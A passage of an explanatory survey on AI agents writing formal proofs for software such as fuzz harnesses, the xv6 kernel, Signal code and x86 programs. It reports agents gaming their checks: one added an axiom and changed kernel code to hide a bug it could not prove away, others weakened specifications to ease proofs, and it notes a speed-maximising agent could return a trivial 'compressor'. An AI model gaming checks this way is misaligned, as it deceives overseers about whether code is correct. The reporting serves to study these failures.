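A harness also tends to use a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. Its reading function mistakenly limits each read to the size of the whole stream instead of the part that remains. The harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. That read starts at position 0, where the two limits are equal, so the harness never crashes and the proof succeeds. But a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes past the end.

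To see how much the real harnesses leave out, the researchers looked at 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, a harness called 22.1% of its library's functions. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. Even when a harness calls a function once, the proof may not cover the other ways of calling it.

Their alternative is a verification harness, which decodes the input bytes into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. An agent works out these rules from the code and documentation, such as reading a stream only while it is open. Allowing illegal sequences would cause crashes that are the harness's fault, and the proof would miss bugs if the harness excluded legal ones. The harnesses for the 29 libraries call 89.3% of the functions on average. Fuzzing with them revealed new bugs, though Lim and colleagues do not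 say how many.

They have not proved that any of these harnesses is free of crashes. Proving that should be considerably harder, because the prover can't follow one fixed sequence of calls and needs an invariant that holds after any legal sequence. In the stream example, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the size of the stream, and the faulty function violates it. A real library may need invariants about many linked structures in memory, stated at the level of machine code. So the 239 finished proofs are impressive evidence that agents can handle very long proofs, but weaker evidence that they can produce the kind of proof a library's users would want.

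### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

A project at MIT comes closer to seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, can be interrupted almost anywhere, and was not designed with verification in mind.

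The main theorem covers the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, including its disk, caches and sudden power failures. In every possible execution, the kernel keeps its internal data consistent, and no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. A further theorem covers screen output. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can display only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages.

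These theorems do not require the system to produce any output, so a kernel that froze would satisfy them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. They did not prove that one process's secrets can't leak to another.

Agents wrote 1.27 million of the development's roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and scripts generated the rest. The agent-written part comes to about 190 lines per line of kernel code, compared with 23 for seL4, partly because the xv6 proof goes down to individual machine instructions. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and cloud computers cost extra. Subscriptions have a flat price, so the same work would probably have cost far more at pay-per-token rates. The agents read 174 billion tokens, almost all of them repeated text from a cache, and wrote 235 million.

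Even if both researchers had worked every day, the xv6 project would have taken less than seven person-months, against twenty person-years for seL4. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the theorems differ and the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools, while the xv6 project could start from Iris and an official RISC-V model. But a difference this large is hard to explain without the agents.

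The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its user programs, one in the official RISC-V model and one in a tool that translates the model into Lean. The researchers found some because a proof failed and others when they tried to write down what a function should do. For example, asking the kernel to kill process number 0 marked an unused entry in the process table as killed, so some later process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it made the function's specification very strange.

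### What the human experts still did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In many, they only told an agent to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they made design decisions, such as which abstraction to use. Together, the prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper.

The agents were good at proofs once the specifications were right, but much worse at large changes to the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe agents that kept adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to the goal. Each time, the researchers found they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. The proof that files survive a power failure took three such attempts.

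Two incidents resemble the misleading proofs in the SP1 verification. In one, an agent could not prove that a file-system function was correct, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug it had not spotted. In the other, the theorem about power failures was vacuous for a while because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one was not finished.

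At first, a function's specification and proof shared a file, and agents often weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Putting them in separate files made clear which files an agent could change. For difficult designs, other agents reviewed the plan before work on the proof began. One agent had been stuck for two days on the part of the kernel that caches disk blocks. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, it finished the proof in one pass of about two hours.

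Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar division of labour for the proofs in a cryptography paper. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A person can have to check a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

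### Signal and ordinary PC software

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the code behind the Signal messenger. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote them. An agent drafts specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then write proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

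The proofs concern machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. They cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing the encryption keys. They establish far more than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. The verified program is smaller than Signal. It is a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages that uses part of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

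Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V. The OSS-Verify proofs do not cover libraries compiled for x86, because these are different programs from the ones that Claude verified. The security company Zellic has begun verifying x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program, from when the operating system loads it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind for a program built with glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

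Much of the difficulty comes from code the programmer didn't write. Before a C program's own code runs, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in the RISC-V work. One of its startup steps compares two strings. The RISC-V string comparison function has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the optimised x86 version that Zellic had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

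The project began in mid-September 2026 and published its first results at the end of October. The results rest on many assumptions, including a particular processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup, and specifies how it must end only if it gets past startup. The project demonstrates that such proofs are possible on x86, but provides little evidence yet of how much they would cost for larger programs.

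### Writing new code to be proved

An agent verifying existing code has to find a proof for whatever the programmers wrote. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the proof follow the code even where a small change to the kernel would have made the proof easier. If the agent writes the code itself, it can choose a program that is easy to verify, as P³ does. But nobody has used the new program yet, so there may be no tests, harnesses or years of experience to compare the specification with.

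The published examples of new code are smaller than the proofs about existing code. One example is Fang and Xiong's RISC-V interpreter. In another, a researcher at zkSecurity has agents write RISC-V assembly directly, without C or Rust, and prove it correct in Lean. The programs will run inside systems like SP1, where failures are hard to diagnose because the public information is mostly meaningless-looking numbers. The idea comes from a 2013 paper. The researcher had long wanted to try it but had been put off by the work of writing the proofs by hand.

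One compromise is to rewrite existing code so that it is easier to prove. The company Runtime Verification did this with a parser from the Linux kernel, translating it from C to Rust. The developers run both versions on the same generated inputs to check that they agree. A tool then translates the Rust version into Lean, where a proof shows that it causes no undefined behaviour on any input. The developers acknowledge that Rust's own rules already guarantee much of this. Unlike a completely new program, the rewrite can also be compared with a working version.

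A theorem about a program can be useful again when an agent tries to make the program faster. For a compression library such as lean-zip, the theorem might be that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. An agent can replace a slow routine with a complicated fast one and try to prove the same theorem again. If the prover accepts the new proof, nobody needs to read the routine to know that it preserves the data. Tests alone could easily miss a mistake that affects one file in a billion, and such mistakes are likely in optimised code.

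The proof guarantees only what the theorem states. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies the theorem, so an agent told to maximise speed might produce one unless something also measures output size. The theorem also does not cover the code that contained lean-zip's two bugs.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes constantly, and a proof about one version of a program does not cover the next. This used to be a strong argument against verification. Even a small change to xv6 can make the compiler choose different instructions and move functions to new addresses, which breaks proofs throughout the kernel. Few human experts would be willing to repair them after every change.

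Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs to a new version of the kernel 26 times. They report that an agent repaired everything within several hours each time. They also had agents write scripts for the most repetitive repairs, such as updating addresses. An agent later moved the entire development from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original work needed. The Lean version was about half as long and compiled about five times as fast.

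Changing a function's specification was much slower than changing its code, because many other proofs may depend on the specification and each may need repair. To prove the theorem about `echo hello world`, the researchers had to strengthen the kernel's guarantees to user programs. They usually discovered one missing guarantee at a time, and each round took about an hour. The agents were also better at writing new proofs than at reorganising old ones, and tended to revert to the earlier design.

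So the old objection is now much weaker for bug fixes, recompilation and optimisation, where the requirements stay the same. It remains serious for software whose requirements change every week. An agent might eventually make those changes easy too, but a person would still have to decide on the new requirement and check that the new specification expresses it. The xv6 evidence also comes from one small kernel over a few months, with its two expert authors present throughout.

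### Will ordinary software come with proofs?

Leonardo de Moura expects proofs to become part of ordinary AI-written software, and there are good economic reasons to take this seriously. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) notes that engineers long regarded verification as useful only in a few niches, if at all. He gives three reasons why this view is changing. Programmers understand less of the code that agents write for them, agents make the proofs cheaper, and once writing code is fast, most of the remaining gains will come from making sure it is correct.

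Gopinathan argues in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that the cost of finding security holes is falling fast, and that most existing software was not built to withstand such scrutiny. If attackers can search a program cheaply and thoroughly, rare bugs that were once unlikely to matter become worth removing.

There were also technical reasons for doubt. In slides from June, Lean (2026) acknowledged that generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant had not yet scaled, in either Rocq or Lean. The proofs about xv6 and Signal show that agents can still produce large results with proof assistants, if necessary by the somewhat brute-force method of writing millions of lines. Checking the Rocq proofs for xv6 takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Lim and colleagues want proofs that several libraries can share, so that agents don't have to prove the same facts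 repeatedly.

The bigger gap in de Moura's case is that verification specialists led all of these projects. The projects show that experts can now verify far more than before, but not that a company without such experts can add proofs to its everyday work, which his prediction would require.

In an example closer to everyday use, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, describes in a post how he asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's Agent SDK in Lean. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification discuss the post and agree that this is an excellent way of finding bugs. But they point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because Claude also wrote the Lean model of the code, and the model may leave out an error or assume that something never happens.

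### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less work to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and describing the program accurately. Before a prover can do anything with a queue that several threads share, for instance, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail and which operations happen in a single step.

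They cite several benchmarks in support. In one, researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a distributed database, implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Such descriptions from the leading language models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

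Another benchmark gave models false mathematical statements to formalise. One was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). A specialised model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable, for the same reason as the faulty SLTI theorem in SP1. The problem was most severe in the models that were best at formalising true statements.

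Lim and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. The experience with xv6 and at Succinct supports this view, as does the gap between fuzz harnesses and the libraries they test. In a sense, OSS-Verify reached 123 libraries because it did not have to solve the specification problem.

Their own work suggests that it has not moved completely, though. They automatically generated harnesses for 29 libraries, which needed only light review, but proving those harnesses remains an open challenge. CoCo-Prover solved only about half of the whole-repository tasks in Vero, where the specifications were given. An agent can now usually find the proof for a single function if the specification is right, but for a large library with complicated internal data, both the specification and the proof are still hard.

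### User interfaces and the label "formally verified"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but doubts that they will suit every layer of a program. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job that engineers can describe mathematically. A user interface is more like the car's seat, for which there are guidelines, customer demands and taste, but no formula for a good one. Programmers can prove individual facts about an interface, but he considers it hopeless to look for a single definition of its correctness.

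The evidence so far fits this well, since none of these projects verified a graphical interface. The closest result is the xv6 theorem about text on a screen, which covers only a short list of commands. If the user types a command that overwrites the shell program, the theorem allows any output from then on.

Keles also wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties proved instead. When seL4 and CompCert appeared, readers could assume that the theorems were worth having, because experts had spent years on them and other experts had reviewed the results. Agents can now produce proofs far faster than anyone can review the statements being proved. A person can usually confirm a bug report, he notes, by running the program. His advice would have helped with several cases above. For example, "verified zlib" implies much more than "this zlib harness does not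 crash on inputs below 64 megabytes".

### Where the specification is simpler than the code

A proof is most attractive when the requirement is much shorter than the program, because a person can then check the requirement and use the prover to check the program. The table gives some examples and lists what each requirement leaves unspecified.

| Software | A short requirement | What it leaves open |
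|---|---|---|
| Compression library | Decompressing compressed data returns the original | How small and how fast |
| Parser for untrusted files | No input causes a crash or an invalid memory access | Whether it reads valid files correctly |
| Optimised routine | It returns the same result as a simple, slow version | Whether the simple version is right |
| Compiler | The compiled program behaves as the source does | How fast the compiled program runs |
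| Operating-system kernel | No program can corrupt the kernel's memory | Whether programs make progress or leak secrets |
| Online shop | Adding an item never reduces the total | Nearly everything the customer sees |

A one-sentence requirement can need a long formal definition. The xv6 theorem about console output depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of Rocq in the official RISC-V model. With that model included, the specification is longer than the kernel. But only 1,591 of the researchers' lines describe the behaviour they wanted. Nearly all the rest describe the computer, and other projects could reuse them.

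This favours low-level software that many people share. Once experts have checked a description of a processor, a proof about a new program needs only the part of the specification that is specific to that program, and careful work on that part can be justified for a library with millions of users. A shop's discount rules have neither advantage. They can be as long as the code that implements them, they belong to one company, and they may change before anyone has finished checking the specification. For such rules, it is probably not worth doing more than proving a few properties and running ordinary tests.
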